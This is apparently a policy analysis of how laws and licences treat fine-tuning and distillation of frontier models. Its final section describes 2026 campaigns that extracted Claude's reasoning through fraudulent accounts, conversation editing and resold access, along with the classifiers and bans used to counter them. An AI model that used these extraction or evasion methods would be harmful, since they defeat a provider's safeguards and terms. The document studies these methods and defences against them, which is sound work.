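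California's Senate Bill 53, passed in 2025 and in effect since 1 January 2026, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. According to the law firm Cooley's analysis, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), New York has since copied this definition almost word for word, and later training can now push a model over the threshold even if the original run did not.

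Under the New York text, published by the New York State Senate (2026), A is not a frontier developer. A's model is above 10^26 operations when R's training is counted. But a frontier developer is a person who has personally used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the definition, and A used 10^21. B qualifies because its own run exceeded the threshold by 20 per cent. About 6.9×10^24 operations went into C's student, which is 7 per cent of the threshold, and S is not part of the legal test.

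On the most natural reading, protecting A this way leaves a gap. Suppose one company trains a model with 9×10^25 operations and another adds 2×10^25. The result is a frontier model, but neither company has used enough computing power to be its frontier developer. A court might instead credit the second company with the total, which would make A a frontier developer after all. Cooley's lawyers advise companies that fine-tune frontier models to check whether the law covers them, so the lawyers evidently do not consider the point settled.

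Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) is clearer about companies that only use other people's models or build applications on them, including through an API. The law does not treat them as frontier developers. As a customer of S, C falls into this group, and its training run is far too small to make it a frontier developer.

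### New York's distillation clause

New York appears to have had, for a while, a rule written for developers like C. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (RAISE, 2025), which the legislature passed in June 2025, defined a frontier model in two ways. The first definition required more than 10^26 operations and a computing cost above $100 million. The second covered a model made by "applying knowledge distillation" to such a model, if the new model's computing cost exceeded $5 million.

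Whether C's student qualifies depends first on the cost. The bill counted only the computing used in the final training run, at average published cloud prices. According to the Commission's guidelines, an H100 chip performs at most 9.89×10^14 operations a second. If C gets 40 per cent of that, its run takes

9.2×10^21 ÷ (9.89×10^14 × 0.4) ≈ 2.3×10^7 seconds ≈ 6,460 hours on one H100

With 16 chips, C's run takes nearly 17 days. The earlier estimate of just under a week, based on Scher and colleagues' figures, implies that the chips run at about their full 16-bit speed, which in practice would require faster, less precise arithmetic. At about $2 per GPU-hour, the price DeepSeek's team used, C's run costs about $13,000. At $10 per GPU-hour, it would cost $65,000. For $5 million at the lower price, a developer could do about 3.6×10^24 FLOP of training, nearly 400 times as much as C does.

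C's main expense was probably buying S's answers, which the bill did not count. If S charged $25 per million tokens, 16 billion tokens would cost $400,000. Counting this expense would have made the cost test a better measure of how much C took from S, but C would still have been far below the floor.

The definition of distillation would have been a second obstacle. It covered supervised training of a smaller model on a larger one or its output, where the student has "similar or equivalent capabilities". C's student would probably match S on some competition problems but fall well short on long tasks, and the bill had no rule for how a court should weigh these results against each other. A developer who let S advise a student during reinforcement learning could also argue that this was not supervised learning.

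Even if a student met the definition, that alone would not have brought C under the law, because the duties applied to "large developers", who had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing for frontier models. The clause therefore mainly affected big companies that distilled their own frontier models into cheaper versions. An outsider could have come under it only by distilling on an enormous scale.

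New York has since repealed the clause. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, and she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendments replaced the whole article with one that closely follows California's law and does not mention distillation. The new version takes effect on 1 January 2027.

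The amendments also removed the part of the bill closest to a treaty prohibition, which barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The remaining duties are mostly disclosure. All frontier developers must publish a report on each new or substantially modified model they deploy, and notify the state of serious safety incidents, normally within 72 hours. Only those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a full plan for managing catastrophic risks. If B were a well-funded start-up with revenue below that threshold, it could deploy a very capable model without publishing such a plan. Universities doing academic research are exempt, as is Empire AI, a public-private research consortium.

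### Counting fine-tuning from 15 per cent

Pistillo and Villalobos proposed several changes to compute thresholds, including one for fine-tuning and two for models that learn from other models. They also suggested adjustments for developers who enlarge a trained model or use unusually large amounts of compute to run one. They were writing about the AI Act and a 2023 US executive order that required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the proposals would fit the state laws or a treaty just as well.

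They wanted to separate ordinary adaptation from fine-tuning that amounts to retraining. Treating all fine-tuning as retraining would cover far too many people. At the end of 2024, Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama alone. They therefore looked for the smallest amount of extra training that would produce a detectable general improvement.

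Their calculation starts from the Chinchilla paper, a 2022 study of how a language model's loss, or prediction error, falls as training computation rises. They put the random variation in loss at about 1 per cent, so one can be 95 per cent sure of an improvement only when the loss falls by about 2 per cent. They take the loss to be proportional to computation raised to the power −0.15. If k is the factor by which computation must grow, then

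0.98 = k^(−0.15), so k = 0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

That is the 14.4 per cent mentioned earlier, rounded up to 15. Several fine-tuning runs would count together towards that share, which closes a gap in the EU's guidelines.

The derivation is neat but shaky. In the Chinchilla paper's formula, part of the loss remains however much a developer trains, and an exponent of about 0.15 describes only the rest, so cutting the total loss by 2 per cent takes considerably more than 14.4 per cent extra computation. The formula also describes more training of the same general kind, whereas a developer chooses fine-tuning data to teach something specific. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves mention an exception, a method that drastically improved a model's performance on practical tasks using 0.1 to 1 per cent of the original computation.

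A threshold of 15 per cent of the original training computation works quite well in practice for A and B. For R, the threshold is 4.5×10^25 FLOP, which B's run reaches and A's does not. It also excludes small organisations, since 15 per cent of a $100 million training run would cost $15 million. But it does not distinguish C's run from an ordinary adaptation that also uses 0.13 per cent of the original computation, because it measures only the amount of computation and not who wrote the training data.

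The EU uses its one-third fraction to decide who is responsible for a modified model, while Pistillo and Villalobos use theirs to decide how much computation to attribute to a model. A consortium would need to decide both.

### Looking at the teacher

One of their proposals for distillation is to regulate every student whose teacher is above the threshold, whatever the student's own size. It is aimed at a company that trains a huge model, never sells it, and distils it into a product just under the limit. The EU's guidelines allow something close to that strategy, since they leave the teacher's training out of the student's total. The proposed rule would also cover C, because its teacher, S, is certainly above any threshold a consortium would set.

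The alternative is Pistillo and Villalobos's tenfold adjustment, applied here by lowering the threshold to 10^25 operations in the United States and 10^24 in the EU. They chose ten as a round figure from quite varied evidence. One set of distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60 per cent less computation, a factor of only two and a half, while a model called MiniMA took a fiftieth of its teacher's computation. Some of the other examples compare the number of parameters rather than the amount of computation.

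Lowering the thresholds tenfold is far too little to cover a student like C's. C's own training run is about 1/1,100 of the lowered American threshold and 1/110 of the European one. If the regulator also counts the training of the open model C started from, the total of 6.9×10^24 passes the lowered European threshold but not the American one. The European rule would then cover C mainly because its open model was already well trained, and it would also cover a hospital that used a few thousand of S's answers to train the same model to write discharge letters.

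The table applies each rule to the three developers. The thresholds in the last two rows are those Pistillo and Villalobos proposed.

| Rule | Status | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, more than a third of original training | Applies now | Not a provider | Provider, at 40% | Not a provider, at 0.13% |
| SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Derivative of R | New covered model | Not covered |
| SB 53 and amended RAISE, above 10^26 | California now, New York from January 2027 | Not a frontier developer | Frontier developer | Not covered |
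| RAISE distillation clause, above $5 million | Repealed in 2026 | Not distillation | Not distillation | Not covered, at about $13,000 |
| Fine-tuning above 15% | Proposal | Does not count | Counts | Does not count |
| Teacher above the threshold | Proposal | Not distillation | Not distillation | Regulated |
| Threshold ten times lower | Proposal | Not distillation | Not distillation | In the EU only, and only if the open model's training counts |

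Every rule about modified weights separates A from B, so this part of the problem seems manageable. Only the teacher rule covers C regardless of the size of its run or the history of its open model.

It also covers many others, such as a student who trains a tiny model on a hundred of S's answers for a class project, or the hospital with its discharge letters, because their teacher model is above the threshold. The burden on regulators depends on the number of student models. Pistillo and Villalobos thought enforcement would be easy because fewer than 40 organisations had trained models above 10^24 operations, but that figure counts only possible teachers. They concede in a footnote that distillation is cheap and that the number could grow, citing Orca, which a team of six distilled from OpenAI's models.

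The rule is also easy to avoid. Suppose a fourth developer, D, trains a model on the answers of C's student. D has no duty because its teacher is far below the threshold, although much of what D's model learns comes indirectly from S. Regulators could close this gap by passing the duty from each student to the next. But the duty would soon cover nearly everyone who trains a language model, because S's answers are all over the web.

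A minimum would help with both problems. New York's lawmakers based theirs on computing cost, which measures distillation poorly because the training is so cheap. The number of tokens taken from the teacher would be a better measure. C took 16 billion and DeepSeek's students needed 4.3 billion, so a minimum of one billion would cover both and exempt the class project and the discharge letters. The consortium could count S's tokens in its own records, but it would have no record of a developer who downloaded R and used that as the teacher instead.

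## Licences that follow a model: Gemma, Llama, DeepSeek and Kimi

The consortium could publish R under a licence that sets conditions on what people do with its answers, and those conditions might apply to a developer who downloads R and uses it as a teacher. Several AI companies already attach such conditions to the weights they release.

### How conditions travel with the weights

Gemma is Google's family of open-weight models. The *Gemma Terms of Use*, in their version of 1 April 2026, cover the models before Gemma 4. They are meant to bind even someone who gets a model from a colleague or a mirror site and has never dealt with Google.

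Anyone who uses, copies or modifies Gemma accepts the terms by doing so, wherever the copy came from. Anyone who passes it on must include the terms and write Google's list of prohibited uses into their own agreement with the recipient, who has the same duty if they pass it on. If someone breaks the terms, Google may end the agreement, and they must then delete every copy of Gemma and of any model derived from it.

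The definition of a derived model matters most for C. It includes modified versions of Gemma and any other model that a developer makes by transferring patterns from Gemma's weights or output "in order to cause that model to perform similarly to Gemma". The listed examples include training on text that Gemma generated. Google was already using this wording in April 2024, and its *Health AI Developer Foundations Terms of Use*, for medical models, also contain it.

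So Google did not forbid distillation, but it gave the developer of a student model the same duties as someone who fine-tunes Gemma. The words "in order to" narrow the definition a little, since a hospital that has Gemma write sample letters to train a spelling checker is not trying to make a model that performs like Gemma.

The weak point in Gemma's terms is how they treat the model's outputs. Google claims no rights in those outputs and does not count them as derived models, so a user can publish a million answers with no terms attached. Someone else who trains a model on those answers may have made a derived model under Google's definition without having used Gemma or seen the terms.

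Companies have a commercial reason to write such definitions. *Shadow Derivatives*, a law review article (McCabe, 2026), argues that lasting advantage in AI comes less from any single output than from the learning that builds up through training, fine-tuning and feedback. McCabe describes allocating this learning by contract as a workaround.

### What the newer licences allow

Google has since dropped these conditions for its newest Gemma models. *Gemma 4* (2026) announced on 2 April that the models, with up to 31 billion parameters, would be released under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that requires little more than keeping the legal notices and marking changed files. Google wanted developers to be able to build without working through "prescriptive terms of service". Apache 2.0 has no clause on using a model's answers to train other models.

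Meta's licences were stricter at first. The *Llama 2 Community License* (2023) forbade using the model or its output "to improve any other large language model", except Llama 2 and its derivatives. This would have stopped C but left A and B free to train Llama 2 itself. By July 2024, Meta had relaxed the rule. The Llama 3.1 licence allows training on outputs, but if the developer distributes the new model, its name must begin with "Llama" (Mitchell, 2024, *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms*). The *Llama 3.2 Community License* (September 2024) and the *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) kept the clause.

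DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, modify and sell the material as long as they keep the copyright notice. The company said explicitly that this included distillation. Meta's licence requires the names of models built on Llama to begin with "Llama", but DeepSeek called its two Llama-based student models DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama.

In July 2025, Moonshot AI tightened its terms by releasing its model Kimi K2 under a *Modified MIT License*, which adds one condition to the MIT text. A product that uses the model or a derivative must prominently display "Kimi K2" if it has more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue. In *A new kind of badgeware license?*, posted to a mailing list about open-source licences, Duan (2025) asked whether this condition would apply to somebody who only used Kimi to clean a dataset and then trained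 their own model on that dataset. He also asked what "derivative works" meant, since the licence did not define the term.

The licence for Kimi K3, published in July 2026 with Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3*, leaves both questions open. It expressly permits fine-tuning but still has no clause on training with outputs. It adds that a business selling access to models needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use if the business and its affiliates earn more than $20 million in any twelve months. Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* calls that threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it. The software developer Willison (2026) noticed that most of the first companies to host K3 charged the same prices as Moonshot.

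Meta's newest large release is also more restrictive than Llama 4 in some ways. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (Meta, 2026) describes an 816-billion-parameter model, released on 15 October under a new licence with "limited commercial terms". Products must display "Built with Muse", and companies with more than $20 million in monthly revenue need a separate licence, according to *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026). Lambert adds that the conditions extend to outputs and derivatives, so it is unclear whether developers can safely use the model to write training data.

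Meta licenses its small models differently. In August 2026 it released Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion parameters, under Apache 2.0. According to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026), Meta distilled it from its Muse model. The licence allows anyone to distil Muse Glimmer again.

The table shows what each licence would mean for the three developers if it applied to the model they use. A and B share a column because the terms of these licences don't depend on the amount of computation used.

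| Licence | A and B, who modify the model | C, who trains another model on its answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma before version 4 | Allowed, must pass the terms on | Same duties as A and B |
| Gemma 4, April 2026 | Allowed | Allowed |
| Llama 2, July 2023 | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Llama 3.1 to 4, 2024–2025 | Allowed, with "Llama" first in the name if distributed | Same naming duty |
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | Allowed | Allowed |
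| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Allowed, with extra duties for large businesses | Not mentioned |
| Muse Spark Open, October 2026 | Allowed, with extra duties for large businesses | Unclear |

Licences do nearly the reverse of the laws in the previous section, which separate A from B quite well but mostly don't cover C. A licence can address distillation directly, because the owner can attach a condition to any use. But companies have written their conditions to protect revenue and reputation. Under Meta's revenue rule, a large hospital group might need permission to offer its model to patients, while B would not, because it is a start-up with no sales yet.

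### Terms for paying customers

Customers who pay to use a model through an API usually face stricter rules. *When Does Distilling GPT Become Theft?*, a July 2026 commentary from Legal Layer, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and the other major providers it names bar customers from using outputs to build a competing model. Google's terms, as passed on by the data company Databricks to its own customers, forbid using a model or its output to develop "a similar or competing product or service" and restrict using outputs to "substitute, replace, or circumvent the use of a Google Model". By contrast, Google let people distil the Gemma models it gave away, subject to conditions.

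Competition is the wrong criterion for the consortium. Suppose A pays for S for a year, then uses the saved answers to train a small model to write discharge letters so that it can cancel the subscription. A seems to be in breach of a clause like Google's. C could argue that its student is for internal use and competes with nothing, even if the student is very good at breaking into computers.

Stability AI, which makes image models, restricts use according to what the developer is building, which is closer to what the consortium needs. According to a summary by the terms-tracking site ConductAtlas, Stability AI's licence lets users create and sell fine-tuned versions but not use the company's core models, or their outputs, to create new foundation models. However, users may train further models on the outputs of their fine-tuned versions, so if R had the same licence, a developer could fine-tune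 it briefly and then distil the fine-tuned copy. C might not even need this step, since a student that starts from an existing open model is arguably not a new foundation model.

### Composer 2

One of these licences came up in a dispute in March 2026, when Cursor launched its coding model Composer 2 without mentioning that it had built the model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* reports that users spotted references to Kimi and pressed the company for an explanation. Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, confirmed that Kimi was the base model and said that it accounted for only about a quarter of the computation behind the final model.

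If that figure is right, Cursor added three times as much computation as Moonshot had used. That is nine times the threshold at which the European Commission would normally treat a modifier as the provider of a new model. Under the licence, a derivative model keeps that status no matter how much training somebody adds to it.

According to *Cursor’s Kimi K2.5 Disclosure Miss, Explained*, the K2.5 licence had the same display rule as K2's, except that the name to display was "Kimi K2.5". Cursor's reported revenue was above $2 billion a year, or about $167 million a month, more than eight times the threshold. As written, the licence therefore required Cursor to show the name prominently in its product. Moonshot employees at first called the launch a violation, then deleted their posts.

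Moonshot posted a friendlier statement from its official account on 20 March. In the statement, which Willison reproduced, Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said it was proud that Kimi K2.5 provided the foundation. It said Cursor used the model through Fireworks AI, which hosts models and runs reinforcement learning for its customers, "as part of an authorized commercial partnership". Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger, whom WhyOps quotes, admitted that leaving Kimi out of the launch post had been "a miss".

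It is unclear whether Cursor broke the licence, because Moonshot's statement does not mention the display rule. Moonshot could have given Cursor different terms, and their partnership may have replaced the rule or not addressed it. A mention in the launch post would not have satisfied the rule, which applies to the product's interface. Cursor named Kimi K2.5 in its later technical report and then built Composer 2.5 from the same checkpoint, so the relationship continued.

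Under Moonshot's next licence, for K3, anyone who uses the model through Moonshot or a certified inference partner is exempt from both the display rule and the requirement for a separate agreement. If Fireworks had been a certified partner under those terms, Cursor would not have had to display the name.

Cursor is a fairly close match for B, since both apply a lot of computation to someone else's weights. The licensor was satisfied with a commercial arrangement and some public credit. A consortium would want to know about a run like that before it started, but in this case the public found out from a name Cursor had forgotten to hide. Lambert says "almost no one complies" with display rules like this one.

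### What a court could enforce

Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, doubt that most of these terms would hold up in court. They found that users routinely break the terms and that model makers had suspended some accounts, but none had sought damages or a court order to enforce them. In October 2026, Lambert still described Meta's licence as unproven in court.

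The main problem is that copyright may not protect a model's weights. Nobody may copy a copyrighted work without the owner's permission, even if they never agreed to any terms. An open-source software licence can bind strangers because it grants that permission on conditions, and anyone who breaks them loses the permission and infringes the copyright. But US copyright protects only what a human author created, and an automatic process produces the weights. Henderson and Lemley conclude that, for the most part, neither weights nor outputs are copyrightable. If they are right, a stranger who finds a copy of R needs no permission to use it and loses no rights by breaking the licence.

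That leaves contract, which binds only those who agreed to it. A developer who ticked a box before downloading R probably agreed, but this is much less certain for someone who got the file from a friend, even if the terms count use as acceptance. If A gives its model to a clinic without the terms, the consortium could sue A for failing to pass them on, but the clinic hasn't agreed to them.

In the United States, even a valid contract may be unenforceable. Contract law is mostly state law, and federal copyright law can override a state claim that is equivalent to a copyright claim. A promise not to copy material that copyright doesn't protect is vulnerable to this argument. Henderson and Lemley expect bans on building competing models to be harder to enforce than bans on harmful uses.

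The usual remedies would also work poorly for the consortium. Damages for breach of contract compensate the owner for a loss, and the owner of a free model loses little money when somebody misuses it. An order to delete the model would be more useful, but nobody can yet prove that every copy is gone, and the Kimi K3 licence has no termination clause. The consortium would first have to prove that the model came from R, which is a separate technical problem. With S, it could close C's account, but C could open another, and large-scale extraction in 2026 relied on many accounts at once.

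Trade secret law might apply to C's conduct even where copyright does not. Companies may normally study a product they have bought to learn how it works. Legal Layer argues that only owners of a product have this right, and that an API customer has only conditional access. The more C hid its purpose and broke terms it had accepted, the more its conduct would look like theft. The argument is stronger for S than for R, because R's published weights cannot be kept secret. Even with S, C could respond that the consortium sold it all 2 million answers.

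### If a treaty stands behind the licence

A treaty would change most of this. The members could put the conditions into national law, which would apply to everyone in their territory whether or not they had accepted a licence, including the clinic that got A's model without the terms. Enforcement would no longer depend on whether weights are copyrightable, and in the United States a federal statute would not face the objection that defeats state contract claims. Courts could impose fines without determining how much money the consortium had lost.

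This is roughly what Henderson and Lemley recommend, though they were writing about private companies. They want "statutory provisions, not private fiat" to separate good uses of AI from bad ones. They think restrictive terms discourage good-faith research, limit competition and create something like copyright where none should exist. They accept that model makers have fewer ways to prevent harm without such terms.

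The consortium exists to limit competition at the frontier, so that objection has little force there, but it still matters for everyone else. A treaty could require members to recognise full ownership of weights and outputs, but this would let the consortium control every use of R, including uses that don't affect safety. Making a few specific acts illegal would achieve as much while giving the consortium less power. Researchers who distil S to study its flaws would need an exemption.

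National courts usually cannot hear lawsuits against an international organisation without its consent, so if the consortium wrongly withdrew hospital A's permission, the hospital might be unable to sue. The treaty should therefore set up an independent tribunal where users can appeal. It should also set minimum penalties, because otherwise B could move to whichever member enforced the rules least.

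Outside the member countries, the consortium would again have to rely on contracts. For S, it could require every customer to agree to arbitration, because courts in most countries enforce arbitration awards made abroad. For R, it could do little except keep products built in breach of the conditions out of members' markets.

### Conditions for R and S

A consortium that wanted A to be free, B to ask first and C to be covered could publish R, and sell access to S, on conditions like these:

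1. Anyone may run, copy, share and modify R, and may charge for doing so.
2. Anyone who wants to bring the training added to R above 4.5×10^25 FLOP needs approval before starting. Training that earlier developers added to the same copy counts.
3. Anyone who wants to train a model on more than a billion tokens written by S needs approval first, and must submit the finished model for testing. The same goes for tokens written by R, unless the model in training is itself a version of R.
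4. Anyone who passes on R, a modified version of it or a dataset above the billion-token limit must include these conditions and a record of the training added so far. Anyone who publishes a modified version must first repeat a standard set of safety tests and publish the results.
5. Anyone who breaks a condition has 60 days to put things right. After that their permission ends, and they must stop using the model and delete it.

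Members would make the second and third conditions law. People who could not reasonably have known where their data came from should be exempt.

The second condition uses the 15 per cent figure from Pistillo and Villalobos. A could repeat its run 45,000 times before it needed approval, while B's plan is 2.7 times over the limit. The third condition limits tokens regardless of how little computation is used, and C's 16 billion tokens are 16 times that limit. The exception for versions of R resembles the one Meta made for Llama 2, and it is safe enough because the second condition already limits such training. D trains on the answers of C's student model. When the consortium approves that model, it could decide whether the model's answers should carry the same limit.

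None of these conditions prevents someone with A's budget from removing R's safeguards at home. The safety tests are required only for published versions, and someone with bad intentions would skip them.

The main burden on ordinary users would be paperwork. Google says developers have made more than 100,000 variants of Gemma, and if R became as popular, each published variant would need test results and a training record. Many developers would build on other people's variants and have to trust those variants' records. If one hobbyist forgot to record a training run, every later total would be wrong, though usually by too little to matter.

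Some harmless projects would also exceed the billion-token limit. Thomson's training included about 67 billion tokens of synthetic text. A law publisher that used R to write that much text for training a small model of a different make would exceed the limit by a factor of about 67. It would probably get approval, but it would have to wait for it.

Some companies would avoid R because of its licence. Lambert considers complex, non-standard licences an unnecessary risk for developers who want their models adopted, and lawyers already understand Apache 2.0. The consortium could keep most of these users by following Meta's example and releasing its small models under a standard licence. A could then use either a weaker model without conditions or R with its five conditions.

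## The 2026 extraction campaigns against Claude

Conditions on the use of S have little effect unless the consortium notices when a customer breaks them. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, faced this problem throughout 2026 and published much of what it found. It sells access to its models but keeps the weights, as the consortium would with S. Most of the figures come from Anthropic, which benefits if governments act against its rivals, and nobody outside the company can check its logs.

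### From 16 million exchanges to 151 million

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract Claude's abilities through more than 16 million exchanges (each a request and Claude's answer). Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies broke its regional restrictions as well as its terms of service.

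MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges and focused on programming and tool use. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges also focused on programming and tool use, as well as data analysis, computer vision and agents that operate a computer.

DeepSeek's campaign was much smaller, at about 150,000 exchanges, but more varied. DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer, which gave the company worked examples to train on. It had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria, so that the grades could serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. It also had Claude write versions of politically sensitive questions that would pass censorship, probably to teach DeepSeek's models to avoid those subjects.

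Anthropic made the next accusation in June, in a letter to senators and White House officials. *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reports Anthropic's claim that operators linked to Alibaba's Qwen laboratory used nearly 25,000 fraudulent accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude between April and June. Anthropic said the operators were after Claude's skill at software engineering and at reasoning through long tasks.

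By September the numbers were far larger. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) named seven laboratories, including the three from February.

| Laboratory | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | What Anthropic says it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Collected Claude's written reasoning, mainly on programming and long tasks |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | Passed its own customers' requests to Claude and kept some of the answers for training |
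| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Much the same as Moonshot |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | Collected reasoning and had Claude clean it up for training |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Replayed its users' coding sessions through Claude |
| SenseTime | Not given | Not given | Bought transcripts of other people's exchanges with Claude |
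| MiniMax | Not given | Not given | Ran a service reselling access to Claude, apparently to collect the exchanges |

Alibaba accounts for about 80 per cent of the 190 million exchanges in the table. Its traffic averaged 1.6 million exchanges a day over the three months and peaked at nearly 3 million. The June and September figures cover overlapping periods, so adding them would count some exchanges twice.

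The increase since February does not mean the laboratories learned ten times as much. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean text it had already collected. Alibaba also used Claude as an ordinary research assistant, to help build its training software and study new model designs. In one ten-day period, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude, and Anthropic believes those customers thought they were talking to Kimi.

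OpenAI made similar complaints in a letter to a House committee on China, and Google did so in a public threat report. Toner called Anthropic's February account the most detailed of the three.

### How a provider recognises extraction

A single request is rarely enough to identify an extraction campaign. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full, which any bank might send for legitimate reasons. The prompt becomes suspicious when hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations of it, all targeting the same narrow skill. Anthropic looks for a very large volume of requests on a few subjects, a repetitive structure, and content that would be especially useful for training a model.

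The number of exchanges per account is a weak sign of extraction. The February campaigns averaged roughly 700 per account, which a busy programmer could generate. Anthropic therefore looks for connections between accounts. DeepSeek's accounts had shared payment methods, identical patterns of use and coordinated timing. Anthropic also runs classifiers (models trained to sort requests into types), some of which are designed to detect attempts to make Claude write out its reasoning.

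To identify the companies behind the accounts, Anthropic relied on IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same people on their own systems. It traced the metadata to particular researchers at DeepSeek and matched it to the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. For MiniMax, it also compared the timing of the activity with the company's published product plans. Anthropic says it has high confidence in all three attributions.

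That confidence seems reasonable for DeepSeek and Moonshot, since a link to named employees is much harder to dismiss as coincidence than matching dates are. But Anthropic has published only its conclusions, not the underlying records, and a treaty body that wanted to punish a member's company would have to present more evidence.

Evidence about who sent the requests also does not establish what they did with the answers. Sometimes the laboratories revealed this themselves. SenseTime had Claude write its distillation software and start and monitor its training runs, so a record of the training passed through Anthropic's systems. Anthropic also states that Alibaba used the material in Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. This is a claim about another company's internal training, which a test of the finished models might support.

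Purchased transcripts are the hardest to detect. The exchanges SenseTime bought came from people who were using Claude for their own purposes through an intermediary that kept copies, so their traffic would look normal. If C bought its 2 million answers this way, the consortium's records would show thousands of ordinary customers, and C would not appear in them.

### The defences of October

In October, Anthropic reported early evidence in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) that new methods had cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99 per cent. The methods mainly protect Claude's written reasoning, which customers normally see only in summary, rather than its final answers.

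Anthropic tested how much Claude's full reasoning helps in training another model. According to *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), a Chinese news report on the announcement, a model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 solved 80.4 per cent of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, while a model trained on summaries solved 71.8 per cent.

The same report describes three layers of defence. The first restricts access to the reasoning. With Anthropic's newest models, API accounts opened after 31 August cannot edit the earlier parts of a conversation, a method people had used to get at the hidden text, and older models cannot read the reasoning of newer ones. The second is a two-stage classifier that blocks attempts to extract reasoning. The third penalises accounts that keep trying, with tighter usage limits and, since 24 September, charges for blocked requests. Anthropic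 has also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after an attack began.

Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the measure as "the number of reasoning tokens extracted by distillers", which Anthropic says is now 10 to 100 times lower than before. This count excludes final answers and, presumably, any extraction that Anthropic failed to recognise. A 90 per cent cut in tokens also does not make student models 90 per cent worse. In Anthropic's own test, the student that saw only summaries scored about a ninth lower than the other student.

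The same cut would still matter if applied to C. Most of C's 16 billion tokens are reasoning, so the cut would leave C with between 160 million and 1.6 billion tokens, fewer than the 4.3 billion that DeepSeek's small models learned from. S's summaries and final answers could make up part of the loss.

OpenAI reported an even sharper improvement on a narrower test. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) describes the company's internal trials, in which attempts to extract protected reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0 per cent of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 per cent against GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's own testers devised these attacks, and outsiders may think of others.

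### What legitimate users pay

Some developers had to rewrite software that depended on editing a conversation. Others have requests blocked by mistake and still pay for them. Anthropic says the classifier's false-alarm rate is below 0.1 per cent, so a hospital that sends 10,000 requests a day might have up to ten wrongly blocked.

Even a rate this low can produce many false accusations, because extraction is a small part of all traffic. Suppose S receives a billion requests a day and 3 million of them are extraction, which is about the daily number Anthropic saw from Alibaba at the peak. A classifier that caught all 3 million and wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of the rest would flag about a million innocent requests, or about a quarter of everything it flagged. That is acceptable if the only consequence is a blocked request, but a consortium should want much more evidence before it closes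 an account or accuses a member state's company.

O'Shei objects to hiding any of the reasoning. Customers pay for those tokens, and on long tasks an agent's written reasoning is often the first sign that it has stopped following orders. If less of it is visible, a customer may notice only after the agent has done something destructive. This objection is especially strong for a consortium whose purpose is safety. The consortium could show the full reasoning to vetted customers who need it for supervision, but each of them would then be a possible source of training data.

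Blocking distillers also costs the provider money. Anthropic turned away distillers whose traffic ran to trillions of tokens, and described the lost revenue as meaningful. It admits that doing nothing would have been easier, since the defences are expensive and illicit distillers are still customers. A consortium that financed itself by selling access to S would also be tempted to tolerate distillers. So would the governments supposed to supervise the project under Forethought's treaty, because it pays members a share of the profits.

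### How much distillation explains

Besides accusing the three companies of breaking its terms, Anthropic argued in its February report that the rapid advances of Chinese laboratories "depend in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models". It said people were therefore wrong to take those advances as proof that export controls on chips had failed. An American official went further, telling Reuters that Washington sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

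Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disputed this in the same article, describing distillation as one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Toner, from outside the industry, took a similar view. She told the senators that distillation clearly helps Chinese companies but is unlikely to be the main reason they keep up, and that Chinese researchers are genuinely innovative. She also said that public information is not enough to determine how much distillation contributes. She spoke in April, before Anthropic reported the much larger campaigns of the summer, so she might now put its contribution higher.

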